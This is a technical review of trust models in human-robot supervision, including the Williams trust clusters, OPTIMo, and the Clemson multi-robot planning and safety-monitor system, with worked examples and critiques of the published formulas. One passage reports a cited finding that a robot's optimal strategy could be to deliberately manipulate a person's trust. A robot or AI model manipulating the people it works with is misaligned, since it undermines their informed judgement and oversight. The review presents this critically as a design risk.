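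The model predicts trust from the robots' performance, which is the recent rate of finding survivors minus half the average rate so far. Steady progress therefore counts as good performance, and performance becomes negative only when the recent rate falls below half the average. At each step:

new trust = *A* × old trust + *B* × performance + *G*

This is a linear equation, similar to Lee and Moray's. It is "switched" because *A*, *B* and *G* take one set of values when performance is good and another when it is poor, so trust can fall faster than it rises. Saturation keeps trust from going past the ends of the scale, as it could in the plant equation. When trust comes within 0.1 percentage points of 0 or 100%, the effect of performance tapers off and *A* changes to push trust back. Two kinds of performance and three zones of trust give six modes.

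Williams and colleagues' model treats the slider setting as a result of trust but, unlike OPTIMo, does not use it to correct the trust estimate. The estimate will therefore not change if a supervisor loses trust for a reason unrelated to the search results and starts to intervene. The researchers fitted the model to the first full session and tested it on the second. Adding an earlier value of trust made little difference, as Lee and Moray also found in the plant.

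The researchers then grouped people by how strongly their trust persisted from one step to the next under good and poor performance:

- 59.2% were "ambivalent", with similar persistence under both.
- 32.6% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to gain it.
- 8.2% were "optimistic", quick to gain trust and slow to lose it.

These shares correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, which makes 49 rather than 51. Williams and colleagues stopped at three groups because a finer division produced groups of one. The labels can also mislead. In the ambivalent group, *B* is 24.2 for poor performance and 8.88 for good, so a shortfall has almost three times the direct effect of an equally large surplus. In the pessimistic group, *B* is negative in both cases. Taken literally, this means that these people lost trust when the search went better, which suggests that the performance score did not capture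 what influenced their reports.

In the second session, the model for the whole population had a larger maximum error than the individual models, while the pessimistic and optimistic group models had smaller ones. Williams and colleagues explain that people reacted differently in the two sessions, so a model built on one person's first session captured quirks that did not last. Xu's comparison of pooled and personal equations suggests the same. But the maximum is an awkward measure here, because the largest error among four people will tend to be smaller than the largest among fifty, whichever model is used.

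For a new person, the system could start with the population model and move to a group model once it had some idea of which group she belonged to. Williams and colleagues expect that assigning someone to a group will be easier than fitting a whole model, but their test used the same people who had defined the groups, so it doesn't show how well this would work for someone new. A short questionnaire might help with the assignment. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* also describes three groups, called Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers, and identifies personal characteristics that could predict a person's group. These groups don't obviously match those of Williams and colleagues, and there may be no standard set of types that carries over between tasks.

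When they published in October 2025, Williams and colleagues had not yet used their estimate to control the robots. They planned to feed it back so that the robots could steer a supervisor's trust towards an appropriate level.

### What an intervention can mean

OPTIMo assumes that people are more likely to intervene when their trust is low or falling. This was reasonable for boundary following, where the share of time people spent intervening was much more closely related to their trust ratings than the robot's failures were. Most participants in *When To Seek Help* (2024) also intervened more when their trust was low. Wang and colleagues' multi-robot system, which extends OPTIMo, assumes the opposite.

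Even in Xu's task, many interventions had little to do with distrust. One participant in the drone study intervened mostly to teach the robot each new boundary. Several users kept intervening although the robot was tracking very well, perhaps because they were bored, curious about the controls or fond of steering. A supervisor may also intervene after seeing a better route, as at the gap between the obstacles.

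OPTIMo handles some of these cases. Its weight for a general tendency to intervene accounts for steady habits, and its "outside reason" covers scheduled changes of boundary. It cannot identify interventions prompted by a better idea, because its data don't mark them.

Suppose that the supervisor in the invented example also has a 50% chance in any step of intervening for a reason unrelated to trust. Her total chance of intervening becomes 55% at a trust of 0.8, 65% at 0.6 and 80% at 0.4. An intervention now lowers average trust from 0.54 to 0.52, instead of to 0.47. If the system kept the old probabilities, it would lower its trust estimate too much after every intervention.

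Trust can also change while the supervisor intervenes just as often, so an estimate based on interventions alone can miss the change. The roboticists in Xu's study flew each route twice and intervened about equally often both times, but their trust ratings differed noticeably between the first and second flights.

Comparing the supervisor's steering with the command the robot would have given could help separate the causes of an intervention. A large difference suggests that she is correcting an error or has a better route. If the two are nearly identical, she probably has some other reason for steering. Xu's software allows this comparison because it keeps calculating the robot's command during manual control. It also displays the command, so the supervisor can see when the robot is ready to resume. Lee and See note that people in manual control cannot tell how the automation would have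 performed, and the display partly solves this problem.

A wrong assumption about behaviour does more harm once a robot acts on it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) computed a robot's best strategy under two assumptions about how trust affects what people do. Under one, the best strategy was to deliberately manipulate the person's trust, and preventing this required adding a reward for gaining trust. A designer who only needs to predict takeovers could leave trust out of the model and estimate how often the supervisor overrides the robot in each kind of situation.

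## The Clemson multi-robot system: computing trust from performance

OPTIMo tracks one person's trust in one robot. Wang and colleagues at Clemson University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory adapted it for a person supervising several robots. In their scenario, identical robots must visit a list of known destinations in an area that the software divides into cells, but they don't know where the obstacles are. In the simulations, each robot senses the eight cells around it and exchanges maps with any robot within the same range. The supervisor can draw a route for one robot at a time.

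For each robot, the system first predicts the supervisor's trust from performance, with an equation modelled on Lee and Moray's. It then corrects the prediction using her actions and reports, as OPTIMo does.

### The equation

At each time step, the expected value of her trust in a robot is:

trustₜ = *A* trustₜ₋₁ + *B*₁ robotₜ − *B*₂ robotₜ₋₁ + *C*₁ humanₜ − *C*₂ humanₜ₋₁ + *D*₁ faultₜ − *D*₂ faultₜ₋₁

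Here "robot" and "human" are performance scores between 0 and 1, and "fault" is a penalty for trouble with obstacles. *A* is the share of the old trust that carries over, and the other coefficients weight the current and previous scores. Wang and colleagues scale the coefficients to keep trust between 0 and 1. Actual trust follows a bell curve around the expected value, and the curve's width reflects how much one person's trust varies.

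As in the plant equation, the subtracted terms cancel part of the previous score's effect, so a score that has just risen adds more to trust than one that was already high.

Wang and colleagues split Lee and Moray's joint performance score in two, so the supervisor's own score has a separate weight in her estimated trust in the robot.

### Robot performance as a share

A robot earns credit for finding obstacles and for reaching destinations:

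robot performance = *C*ₒ × (obstacles it has found ÷ obstacles the whole team has found) + *C*g × (destinations it has reached ÷ destinations the whole team has reached)

The two weights, *C*ₒ and *C*g, add up to 1, and the counts run from the start of the mission. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and three robots have together found ten obstacles and reached two destinations. Robots 1 and 2 have each found four obstacles and reached one destination, so each scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. Robot 3 has found two obstacles and reached no destination, so it scores 0.10.

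The three scores always add up to 1 once the team has found an obstacle and reached a destination, so one robot's success lowers the scores of the others. Adding a fourth robot would reduce the average from 0.33 to 0.25 even if all four worked perfectly. A robot that happens to cross open ground will also score worse than an identical one in a cluttered corner.

Spencer (2015), in *Analysis and Synthesis of Effective Human-Robot Interaction*, presented an earlier version of the model that used raw counts. Raw counts can only grow, and the axis on his plot of simulated trust runs up to 12. Using shares solved the problem of scale, but it meant that one robot's measured performance could rise only if another's fell.

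Wang and colleagues' explanation of their results doesn't always match the formula. In their demonstration, Robot 2's performance score dropped at step 319, which they attribute to an obstacle on its planned path. But the score is the robot's share of the obstacles found, and detecting an obstacle can't lower that share. The score could have dropped because a teammate found an obstacle, or the software may have calculated it differently from the published formula.

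### Workload and human performance

The system measures workload as a running average of how busy the supervisor has been:

new workload = old workload + (busy − old workload) ÷ τ

"Busy" is 1 while she is planning for a robot and 0 otherwise. The constant τ (tau) controls how quickly the average responds. With τ set to 5, a workload of 0.375 rises to 0.5 in the first step after she starts planning for a robot, and would reach 0.6 in the next if she were still planning.

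This measure counts only route planning, so a supervisor counts as idle while she anxiously watches three camera feeds or answers questions about her trust.

Human performance depends on workload and, for the robot she is helping, on the number of obstacles within its sensing range:

- For the robot being helped, human performance = 1 − workload^(obstacles in range + 1)
- For every other robot, human performance = 1 − workload

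At a workload of 0.5 with two obstacles in range, the score is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 for the robot being helped and 0.5 for the others. With no obstacles in range, all the robots would score 0.5.

Wang and colleagues reason that people find detailed routes better than the planner does, so their advantage grows as the surroundings become more complex. That is plausible for finding a way through the gap between two obstacles, but the formula also gives a nearly overloaded supervisor a higher performance score when the route gets harder. At a workload of 0.9, the score almost doubles, from 0.27 with two obstacles in range to 0.52 with six. One could equally expect clutter to cause more mistakes, especially when the supervisor sees it through a robot's camera.

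The human performance score depends only on the supervisor's workload and the number of obstacles, so a route that hits a wall scores the same as a good one if those two values are the same. An idle supervisor scores a perfect 1 for every robot.

### Faults and their sign

The published formula for faults is:

fault = −(obstacle regions the robot entered before sensing the obstacle ÷ obstacles it has detected)

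Wang and colleagues say this score ranges from 0 to 1, but the minus sign makes it range from −1 to 0. Because the score is negative when there are faults, *D*₁ must be positive for a new fault to lower trust. The sign is probably left over from Spencer's version, which multiplied the number of faults by a "negative penalty". Lee and Moray instead gave faults positive codes and subtracted them.

Wang and colleagues also define faults more broadly in their text than in the formula. In the text, a robot incurs the penalty if it enters an obstacle region or detects an obstacle on its planned path, and a near miss counts too. In the demonstration, a fault occurred as soon as a robot sensed an unknown obstacle on a path that the supervisor had drawn. Under this broader definition, a robot exploring unknown ground will keep incurring faults even when it works as intended, because it will keep finding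 obstacles on its planned path.

Either way, the counts are cumulative. After one fault and five detected obstacles, the score is −0.2. It rises to −0.1 after ten obstacles but never returns to 0, whereas the fault code in Lee and Moray's plant went back to 0 when the fault cleared. If the robot reaches open ground after a fault, it has no new obstacles to detect, so it keeps the whole penalty however well it drives.

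### A worked example

The coefficients below are invented. With them, trust in a robot with perfect performance, no faults and an idle supervisor would be 1 in the long run.

- *A* = 0.7
- *B*₁ = 0.4 and *B*₂ = 0.2
- *C*₁ = 0.2 and *C*₂ = 0.1
- *D*₁ = 0.4 and *D*₂ = 0.2

Robots 1 and 2 both have a performance score of 0.45 and no faults, and trust in each has settled at 0.51. Workload is 0.375, so human performance is 0.625 for both. The supervisor then starts planning for Robot 1, which has two obstacles in range, and workload rises to 0.5.

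| | Robot 1 (being helped) | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot performance, before and after | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Human performance, before and after | 0.625, 0.875 | 0.625, 0.5 |
| Faults | 0 | 0 |
| Trust, before and after | 0.51, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.48 |

For Robot 1, the sum is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.875 − 0.1 × 0.625 = 0.56. The two robots performed equally well, but their trust values now differ by more than 0.07, only because the supervisor chose one of them.

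In the next step, Robot 1 senses an unknown obstacle on the path she drew. It has now detected five of the team's eleven obstacles, so its performance score rises to 0.48, while its fault score becomes −0.2. Workload reaches 0.6 and three obstacles are in range, so human performance is 0.87. Trust in Robot 1 drops from 0.56 to 0.50. If a programmer followed the stated range and entered the fault as +0.2, trust would rise to 0.66 instead.

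### How the supervisor's input corrects the estimate

The system continuously tracks whether the supervisor is intervening. Every 35 time steps, she reports in a window whether her trust in each robot has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Every 100 steps, she uses another window to rate each robot on a continuous scale from full distrust to full trust.

For each possible pair of old and new trust values, the system multiplies the equation's probability for that change by the probabilities of her intervention, her report and her rating. Between questions, the system uses only the equation and her interventions.

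A rating pulls the estimate towards the stated value. If the supervisor rates Robot 2 at 0.7 when the equation puts it at 0.48, and the system considers the two sources equally reliable, the estimate moves to 0.59. How long the correction lasts depends on *A*. With the invented value of 0.7, 97% of the correction would be gone within ten steps, long before the next rating. For half of it to remain after 100 steps, *A* would have to be at least 0.993. If the fitted value is much lower than that, a rating can correct an error in the equation's estimate only briefly.

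The system acts on the most probable value of trust rather than the average, which Xu recommended because it is less prone to sudden jumps. This matters because a sudden rise in the estimate leads a robot to ask for the supervisor's help.

### Can the intervention probability fall below one half?

To model their assumption that higher trust brings more interventions, Wang and colleagues give this formula as an example:

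probability of intervening = S(ω₁ × trust now − ω₂ × trust before)

S is the same logistic function as in OPTIMo, and the weights ω₁ and ω₂ (omega) are both positive. S equals one half when its input is 0, so the probability falls below one half whenever ω₂ × trust before is greater than ω₁ × trust now. However, the formula still works poorly when trust is steady.

With invented weights of 6 and 4 and steady trust, the probability of an intervention is 55% at a trust of 0.1, 73% at 0.5 and 86% at 0.9. It falls below one half only if trust loses more than a third of its value in a single step. These figures are impossible for a team of three, because the supervisor can help only one robot at a time, so the average probability per robot can't exceed one third.

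Swapping the weights to 4 and 6 makes interventions rarer but reverses how they depend on trust. The probability of intervention is 45% at a steady trust of 0.1 and 14% at 0.9, so the supervisor would be more likely to help robots she trusts less.

The formula needs a constant term, like the one in OPTIMo's version. Subtracting 3 inside the first version gives 6% at a trust of 0.1, 12% at 0.5 and 23% at 0.9, which is much closer to what the designers describe. They offer the formula only as an example, so their software may have included such a constant.

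Without a constant, the error would affect the trust estimate at nearly every step. Robot 2 stayed in autonomous mode throughout the demonstration. With weights of 6 and 4 and no constant, the probability of a step without an intervention is 45% if trust is steady at 0.1 and 14% if it is steady at 0.9. Each such step would therefore favor the lower trust level by a factor of about three, even though the supervisor was only busy elsewhere. With the constant, the probabilities are 94% and 77%, so the evidence is appropriately weak.

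### Fitting the model

Each supervisor needs her own set of parameters. In the demonstration, the supervisor first completed a training session of 158.59 seconds. The software then ran for another 256.12 seconds to complete four rounds of expectation maximization, the same general method that Xu used. This all happens before the mission, so it does not slow down the robots.

In each round, the software works forward through the session to estimate trust at each step, then backward to revise those estimates using later evidence, and then adjusts the parameters to fit.

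The whole process took about seven minutes, whereas collecting data alone took about 20 minutes in Xu's study. But a shorter process also yields less data. The demonstration lasted 572 steps. If the training session was about as long, it produced five ratings and 16 reports of change per robot, from which the software had to learn at least ten parameters. Wang and colleagues stopped when the errors had converged to within 10⁻¹⁰, so another round would have changed almost nothing. Errors can converge this closely even when a model predicts trust poorly.

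### How far the data test the model

Wang and colleagues gave the supervisor a list of events and the answer to choose for each, so she did not decide freely what counted as a gain or loss of trust. The middle column below shows what the published formulas do for each event.

| Event | Performance and fault scores | Instructed answer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot finds an obstacle beside its path | Performance rises | Gain |
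| The robot reaches a destination | Performance rises | Gain |
| The robot finds an obstacle on its path and changes route | Performance rises; a fault under the broader definition | Lose |
| The robot changes route to avoid another robot | No change | Lose |
| The robot meets an unknown obstacle on a path she drew | Performance rises; a fault under the broader definition | Lose |
| Nothing changes | No change, unless a teammate succeeds | Unchanged |

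If estimated trust rises when a robot reaches a destination and the operator then reports a gain, the agreement shows that she followed the instructions, but it isn't independent evidence that the robot's success made her trust it more. Fixed answers do let one person respond quickly and consistently about three robots, which was useful because the team was mainly demonstrating that its software worked.

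The instructions support only part of the equation. In the demonstration, estimated trust in Robot 2 dropped at steps 125 and 367 because the supervisor was helping the other two robots and the human performance score for Robot 2 fell. Under the instructions, being busy with another robot is not a reason to report a loss of trust, so a supervisor who followed them would have chosen "unchanged". The project report on the earlier robot-driving experiments describes operators who trusted the robot more when they were less aware of its surroundings, which suggests the opposite effect.

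The supervisor's interventions also depend on the trust estimate, so they are not independent evidence of her trust. She can plan for a robot only after it sends a request to pass between obstacles, and a rise in the estimate prompts that request. If she agrees, her agreement counts in the model as a further sign of trust, so an estimate that was too high can seem to be confirmed.

The instructions for the ratings are looser. The supervisor only had to rate how much she trusted the robot, given all her experience with it. However, the interface also displayed the system's current trust estimates, which could have influenced a supervisor who was unsure what number to give.

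By design, estimated trust in a robot falls after a fault even when a human drew the robot's path. Wang and colleagues point out that either the human or the robot can cause a fault, and that trust falls in both cases. In the demonstration, the supervisor drew a path for Robot 3 that ran into an unknown obstacle, and estimated trust in Robot 3 fell. Spencer describes a similar drop in his earlier simulation, after a robot followed the operator's route until it nearly hit an obstacle.

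Real supervisors may well blame the robot for their own mistakes, and caution after any near miss can be justified. But the system also uses the trust estimate to assign work, so Robot 3 lost a destination partly because of a route it did not plan. Counting faults on the robot's own paths separately from faults on the supervisor's would make it possible to test whether people react to both in the same way.

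The demonstration was a single run with three simulated robots, and it did not compare predicted trust with ratings the model had not yet seen. A better test would hide the trust display, drop the list of correct answers and check whether the model predicts the next rating more accurately than repeating the last one would.

### Later versions

Wang and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. They model trust in each robot separately, although a supervisor who sees one robot fail may well lose trust in an identical one. They also planned to adopt a proper workload model, because larger teams would make overload more likely.

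In her final report to the US Air Force, *Trust-based Human-Robot Collaboration (HRC) for High-Level Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, Wang (2020) describes an extension in which trust in neighbouring robots is correlated. She also claims improvements in accuracy and responsiveness, based on data from an interaction study, but gives no figures.

Other work from the group changed the inputs to the trust calculation. Liao, Wang and Zheng (2018), in *Human-Robot Trust Integrated Task Allocation and Symbolic Motion Planning*, used robot performance, a safety coefficient, the person's cognitive workload and an overall evaluation of how the system had allocated tasks. Zheng, in *Multi-Robot Symbolic Task and Motion Planning Leveraging Human Trust Models*, argues that trust models commonly give too little weight to the environment. In the 2018 equation, surrounding clutter affects trust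 mainly by increasing the supervisor's assumed skill. Zheng models the environment's effect on trust directly, and chooses experiments one after another to learn the parameters from less data.

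## The Clemson multi-robot system: handing planning over and taking it back

Wang and colleagues use their trust estimates to decide when a robot should ask the supervisor for a route and which destinations each robot should visit. To prevent collisions, the system relies instead on the planner each robot uses in autonomous mode and on a safety monitor that can cancel a route the supervisor has drawn.

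### Why the planner misses the gap

In autonomous mode, a robot plans its route on a map of rectangular cells and treats a cell as blocked if it contains any part of an obstacle. It drives from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next, moving only up, down, left or right. Its controller keeps it inside the cells on its route, so a route that avoids obstacles on the map also avoids them on the ground. Wang and colleagues call this symbolic motion planning because the planner works with labels such as "obstacle" and "destination" instead of exact shapes.

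The robots' instructions are written in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In plain English, they are:

- Some robot eventually reaches each destination.
- Whenever a robot senses an obstacle in a cell, it does not enter that cell next.
- Whenever robots are about to collide, they wait or replan.

The software finds a route with a model checker, a program that tests whether a system always obeys a rule and produces a counterexample if it doesn't. The software uses the model checker to test the claim that the robot can never reach its destination without entering a closed cell. If a route exists, the claim is false and the counterexample is the route.

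In Wang and colleagues' example, a robot must travel from cell 5 to cell 15, and cell 10 contains a gap between two obstacles. The layout below fills in the details with invented obstacles. One covers the upper right corner of cell 10 and the other its lower left corner. Each obstacle touches four cells, including cell 10, so together they close seven.

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
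| 5 (start) | 6 (closed) | 7 (closed) | 8 |
| 9 (closed) | 10 (closed) | 11 (closed) | 12 |
| 13 (closed) | 14 (closed) | 15 (goal) | 16 |

The planner's shortest route runs through cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12 and 16 and takes eight moves. A person can send the robot diagonally through cell 10, a distance of about 2.8 cell widths. Part of that saving comes from the fact that the planner can't use diagonal moves, so its route would take four moves even on an empty map.

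Smaller cells would reveal the gap, but Wang and colleagues argue that planning would then require too much computation. If each cell were a quarter as wide, there would be 256 cells instead of 16. For a planner that handles three robots together, the possible combinations of positions would rise from 4,096 to nearly 17 million.

This objection is weaker for their own system, where each robot plans separately over only part of the map. A map of 256 cells is small for a computer, and an engineer could divide only the cells next to obstacles. The supervisor's lasting advantage is probably that she can notice things through the camera that the map does not record. That advantage isn't needed in the published example, because a finer map would show the same gap.

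### A request when trust rises

At each time step, the software applies the following rule:

1. Find the most probable value of trust in each robot.
2. Subtract the most probable value at the previous step.
3. Select the robot with the largest rise, using some order of priority if there is a tie.
4. If the rise exceeds a threshold, ask the supervisor to plan for that robot.
5. Switch to the manual mode only if she agrees.

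The operator accepts by pressing the robot's coloured button on a gamepad, then sets waypoints with a mouse. The threshold is 0.07 in an illustration of the interface and 0.05 in the main simulation. Wang and colleagues do not explain either value.

The rule responds to a rise in trust and ignores its level, as these invented figures show:

| | Trust before | Trust now | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
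| Robot 2 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Robot 3 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

Robot 2 asks for a route when the threshold is 0.05, although the supervisor trusts it least, and no robot asks when the threshold is 0.07. A robot whose trust estimate rises by 0.04 at every step could go from 0.30 to 0.90 in 15 steps without asking.

This is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of switching to manual planning "once sufficient trust has been developed", which refers to a level of trust. Spencer's earlier version did use the level, pairing the operator with the most trusted robot, which would be Robot 1 in the example above. A drawback is that one robot could occupy the supervisor for as long as it remained the most trusted, whether or not it needed a route.

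A rise in estimated trust may be useful for finding gaps, which has little to do with trust. The estimate jumps when a robot finds an obstacle, and there may be a gap nearby. In the main simulation, Robot 1 requested a route after meeting obstacles that raised its trust estimate. But the estimate also rises when a robot reaches a destination, where there may be no gap. If the aim is to find gaps, the software could look for pairs of nearby obstacles on the robot's map.

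The trigger also weakens as the mission goes on, because the performance score in the trust equation is a robot's share of everything the team has found. With the invented coefficients from the earlier worked example, the robot that finds the team's first obstacle gains 0.20 in trust, enough to trigger a request. If the same robot later finds the team's twentieth obstacle, having found five of the first nineteen, it gains less than 0.01. The later discovery is just as likely to reveal a useful gap, but it would not trigger a request.

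### Which way should trust move control?

Many systems bring a person in when trust is low. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot clearing a table, where a person with low trust intervenes if the robot starts with a wine glass. Wang and colleagues' system instead brings a person in when trust is high.

In both cases, high trust permits the riskier option. At the table, that option is letting the robot carry the glass, so the person does not intervene when trust is high. At the gap, it is sending the robot between two obstacles on a route its own planner would reject, so the person intervenes when trust is high. A designer can therefore decide whether high trust should trigger human intervention by asking which mode demands more of the robot.

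For this to work at the gap, the estimate has to reflect how well a robot can follow a drawn route. Wang and colleagues' estimate depends mostly on other things, such as how many obstacles and destinations the robot has found compared with its teammates. Their robots are identical and use the same controller in both modes, so if one can follow a route through a gap, the others can too. But their surroundings differ, and the supervisor's help is worth much more to a robot facing a long detour than to one with a clear path.

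In the 16-cell example, the detour is 8 cell widths long and the shortcut through the gap is 2.8. If the gap is blocked, suppose the robot discovers this halfway through, turns back and takes the detour, travelling about 10.8 cell widths in total. Trying the gap then shortens the trip on average if the chance of getting through is above 35%.

This assumes that a failed attempt only wastes time. If one failure in ten caused a crash as bad as 200 extra cell widths of travel, the chance of getting through would have to be above 82% to justify the attempt. High confidence is therefore essential when nothing prevents a crash, but much less important when a reliable monitor does. Wang and colleagues have a monitor, which weakens their case for requiring high trust. The supervisor's limited time could still justify being selective, but then the best candidate is the robot that would save the most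 time.

Under their rule, a robot whose trust estimate is falling never requests help, and the supervisor cannot take over planning without a request. Spencer's version let the supervisor step in when robots got stuck trying to avoid each other. The later system handles that case automatically, but it offers nothing similar for a robot with a faulty sensor or a wrong map.

In her final report to the US Air Force, Wang gives a broader list of reasons to intervene, including correcting a robot's mistakes, assigning shorter or safer paths and changing the objective. A system that allows all of these interventions needs more than one trigger. Low trust is a sensible reason to check for mistakes, but it is little help in judging whether a shorter path exists, and a change of objective may have nothing to do with trust.

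### Taking planning back

While a robot follows the supervisor's route, the monitor repeatedly measures the robot's distance from each known obstacle. If any distance falls to a set limit, the monitor reports a violation and the software returns the robot to autonomous mode. The violation also counts as a fault, which lowers estimated trust in the robot.

In the simulation, the robot does not alert the supervisor when it finds an obstacle and goes back to its own plan, so she has to notice this herself. Wang and colleagues allow for an alert as an alternative. This seems better for someone watching three robots, who might otherwise keep adding waypoints to a route that a robot has abandoned.

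The monitor is partly based on Simplex, a software design that Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way to upgrade factory and defence systems without shutting them down. A new controller runs the machine, but a simpler, trusted one takes over if the new one pushes the machine towards a dangerous state. To demonstrate this, they used a computer to balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into its control software. They report that the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

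Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, applied the same idea to people. One of his examples is a hospital patient who can press a button to get more painkiller from a pump. Nobody can prove that the patient will always press it wisely, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Similarly, the Clemson robot has to be safe whatever route the supervisor draws.

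Before carrying out a command, however, Sha's Simplex system checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. Wang and colleagues' monitor checks only the robot's current distance from obstacles. This works in their simulation because commands set the robot's velocity directly, so it can stop instantly.

A real robot needs room to brake. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react and slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 0.55 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 1.6 metres from 2 metres per second. In a gap 1.6 metres wide, the centre of the robot is never more than 0.8 metres from the nearer obstacle. A fixed minimum distance set for the higher speed would therefore cancel every route through the gap, even if the robot was driving safely between the obstacles, whereas a test of the path ahead could let it continue.

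Handing back control in the middle of a gap raises another problem. Wang and colleagues define the planner's possible starting cells as those without obstacles, so if the monitor restores the autonomous mode while the robot is in cell 10, the planner has to start from a cell that its map marks as closed. Spencer made the robot return to the previous region first. That works in the 16-cell example, where the previous region is cell 5, but in a longer gap the previous region may be closed too.

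### What the guarantees assume

Wang and colleagues say that a robot under this monitor "is guaranteed to never collide with an obstacle". The guarantee depends on the monitor having the obstacle's location, measuring the distance correctly and acting in time. Sha lists similar conditions for Simplex. The simple controller must be protected from corruption by faults in the unproven part, run on time and keep working despite any fault the designers have planned for.

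Sensing matters because a monitor cannot measure the distance to an obstacle the robot has not yet sensed. The fault score implies that a robot may enter an obstacle region before it senses the obstacle, though it can enter a cell that contains an obstacle without hitting it.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the robots will eventually reach every destination, under four assumptions:

- A route of open cells connects every pair of open cells.
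- Each robot can communicate over a distance greater than the size of a cell.
- The supervisor plans only when a robot asks to pass between obstacles, and always returns control within a finite time.
- Every robot keeps acting, although waiting for a while counts as an action.

The main difficulty in the proof is that robots can get in each other's way. Two robots that meet in a corridor one cell wide may block each other permanently, which is called deadlock. Swapping destinations could free them, but repeated swaps might send them back and forth forever, which is called livelock.

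To prevent both, the software numbers the destinations. When robots meet, the lowest-numbered destination among them stays with its current robot if the way is clear. Otherwise it goes to the robot farthest along the planned path towards it. Suppose Robot 1 is six moves from destination 1, and Robot 2 is blocking its path four moves from that destination. Robot 2 takes over destination 1, which cuts the remaining distance to four moves. Because each swap shortens the distance to the lowest-numbered destination, some robot eventually reaches it, and the same argument then applies to the next.

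This argument covers swaps made when robots meet. The system also moves destinations between robots after a drop in trust, and the proof does not require the new robot to be closer. A complete proof would have to show that these transfers cannot undo progress indefinitely.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in many real environments some robots could not reach every destination. The assumption about the supervisor can also fail, for example if she accepts a request and then answers an urgent call. A time limit on manual planning would enforce this assumption.

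Even if all the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees only that the mission will eventually finish, however long that takes. The proof also does not depend on the trust estimate, since the same argument would apply if robots asked for routes at random near obstacles. Any benefit from using trust to time the requests would have to be in time or effort saved.

### The three-robot simulation

The main demonstration had three simulated robots and seven destinations. Robots 1 and 2 started with two destinations each and Robot 3 with three. All three robots started with equal trust estimates.

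| Time step | Event |
|---|---|
| 124 | All three robots have reached their first destinations. Estimated trust in Robot 3 rises by more than 0.05, so it asks for a route and the supervisor draws one. |
| 246 | Robot 3 senses an unknown obstacle on that route. Its trust estimate falls, and it passes its current destination to Robot 1. |
| 342 | Robot 3 finishes at its last destination. |
| 366 | Robot 1 meets obstacles, its trust estimate rises and it asks for a route. The supervisor draws one between the obstacles. |
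| 475 | Robot 2 finishes, having stayed in the autonomous mode throughout. |
| 572 | Robot 1 finishes, having reached its own destinations and the one it received from Robot 3. |

The run shows that planning can pass to the supervisor and back, and that a robot can follow her route between obstacles. But Wang and colleagues do not compare it with one in which the robots always planned for themselves, and they report no measured saving in time, distance or effort. Robot 1's passage between the obstacles probably shortened that part of its trip. Robot 3's route may have delayed it, since the robot followed it for 122 steps without reaching its destination.

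The reassignment may also have delayed the finish. Robot 3 was idle for the last 230 steps while Robot 1 was still working, partly on the destination that Robot 3 had given up. Robot 1 might have been in a better position to take it, but Wang and colleagues say it was chosen because it had the largest change in trust at that moment. Elsewhere they say that robots with more trust receive more destinations, which is a different criterion, since a robot's trust can be rising quickly but still be lower than another's.

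Spencer's earlier simulation also included one failed human route and one successful one. The supervisor guided Robot 2 between two obstacles and towards its next destination, but it nearly hit a third obstacle. The system then gave Robot 2's remaining work to Robot 1, the most trusted robot, which finished by following her plan. Across the two demonstrations, near collisions or unknown obstacles ended two of the four human routes described. The researchers wanted to show the monitor working, so this is not an estimate of how often human routes fail, but it does show that any comparison should include the consequences of a failed shortcut.

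A fair test would compare three conditions on the same maps: autonomous planning alone, requests to the supervisor whenever a robot's map suggests a possible gap, and requests triggered by trust. It would measure both the supervisor's planning time and the length of the mission. If the trust rule did no better than the map rule, the training session it needs for each person would be wasted effort.

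### Sharing out jobs by trust

A later paper by the same group focused on using trust to assign work. Liao and colleagues simulated five robots, each able to perform only some of seven possible actions. The software chooses the allowed way of dividing the actions that gives the highest total trust in the robots doing them. When a robot finishes an action and trust is high enough, it asks the supervisor whether it may reassign the remaining work.

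In the simulation, this happened at step 110. Robot 2 (trust estimate 0.3167) replaced Robot 3 (0.2818) on action *f*, and Robot 5 (0.3666) replaced Robot 1 (0.3566) on action *c*. The difference on *c* was only 0.01, and the total does not include travel distance, so the rule could send a robot across the map for a tiny gain in trust.

Adding up trust also favors longer plans, because every extra action increases the total. One of the tasks could be completed either by *f* alone or by *g* followed by *f*. If every robot had a trust estimate of 0.3, the short version would score 0.3 and the long one 0.6. This scoring may be why the initial plan in the simulation included the unnecessary *g*. Using the average trust per action would remove this bias but would still ignore distance.

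When the supervisor accepts a reassignment, the model also raises its estimate of trust in a robot that receives an action it can do and lowers it for one that could have done the action but was passed over. Liao and colleagues intend this to represent how trust in one robot affects trust in others. But it means a robot chosen by a narrow margin gains an advantage in the next round before it has done any of its new work.

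The model's battery adjustment does help predict future performance. When a robot's battery is low, the software divides the robot's performance score by the number of actions it can do, so the robot is less likely to receive more work. A scheduler could use the battery level in the same way without calling the result trust.

### Flying robots, off-road teams and tests with people

Wang's final report also describes an extension to quadrotors, which are small four-rotor aircraft. The extension keeps the trust estimate and the monitor, and adds a controller for avoiding unexpected obstacles, including moving ones. The controller addresses a weakness of the ground system, whose map treats obstacles as fixed. The team demonstrated the design in simulation.

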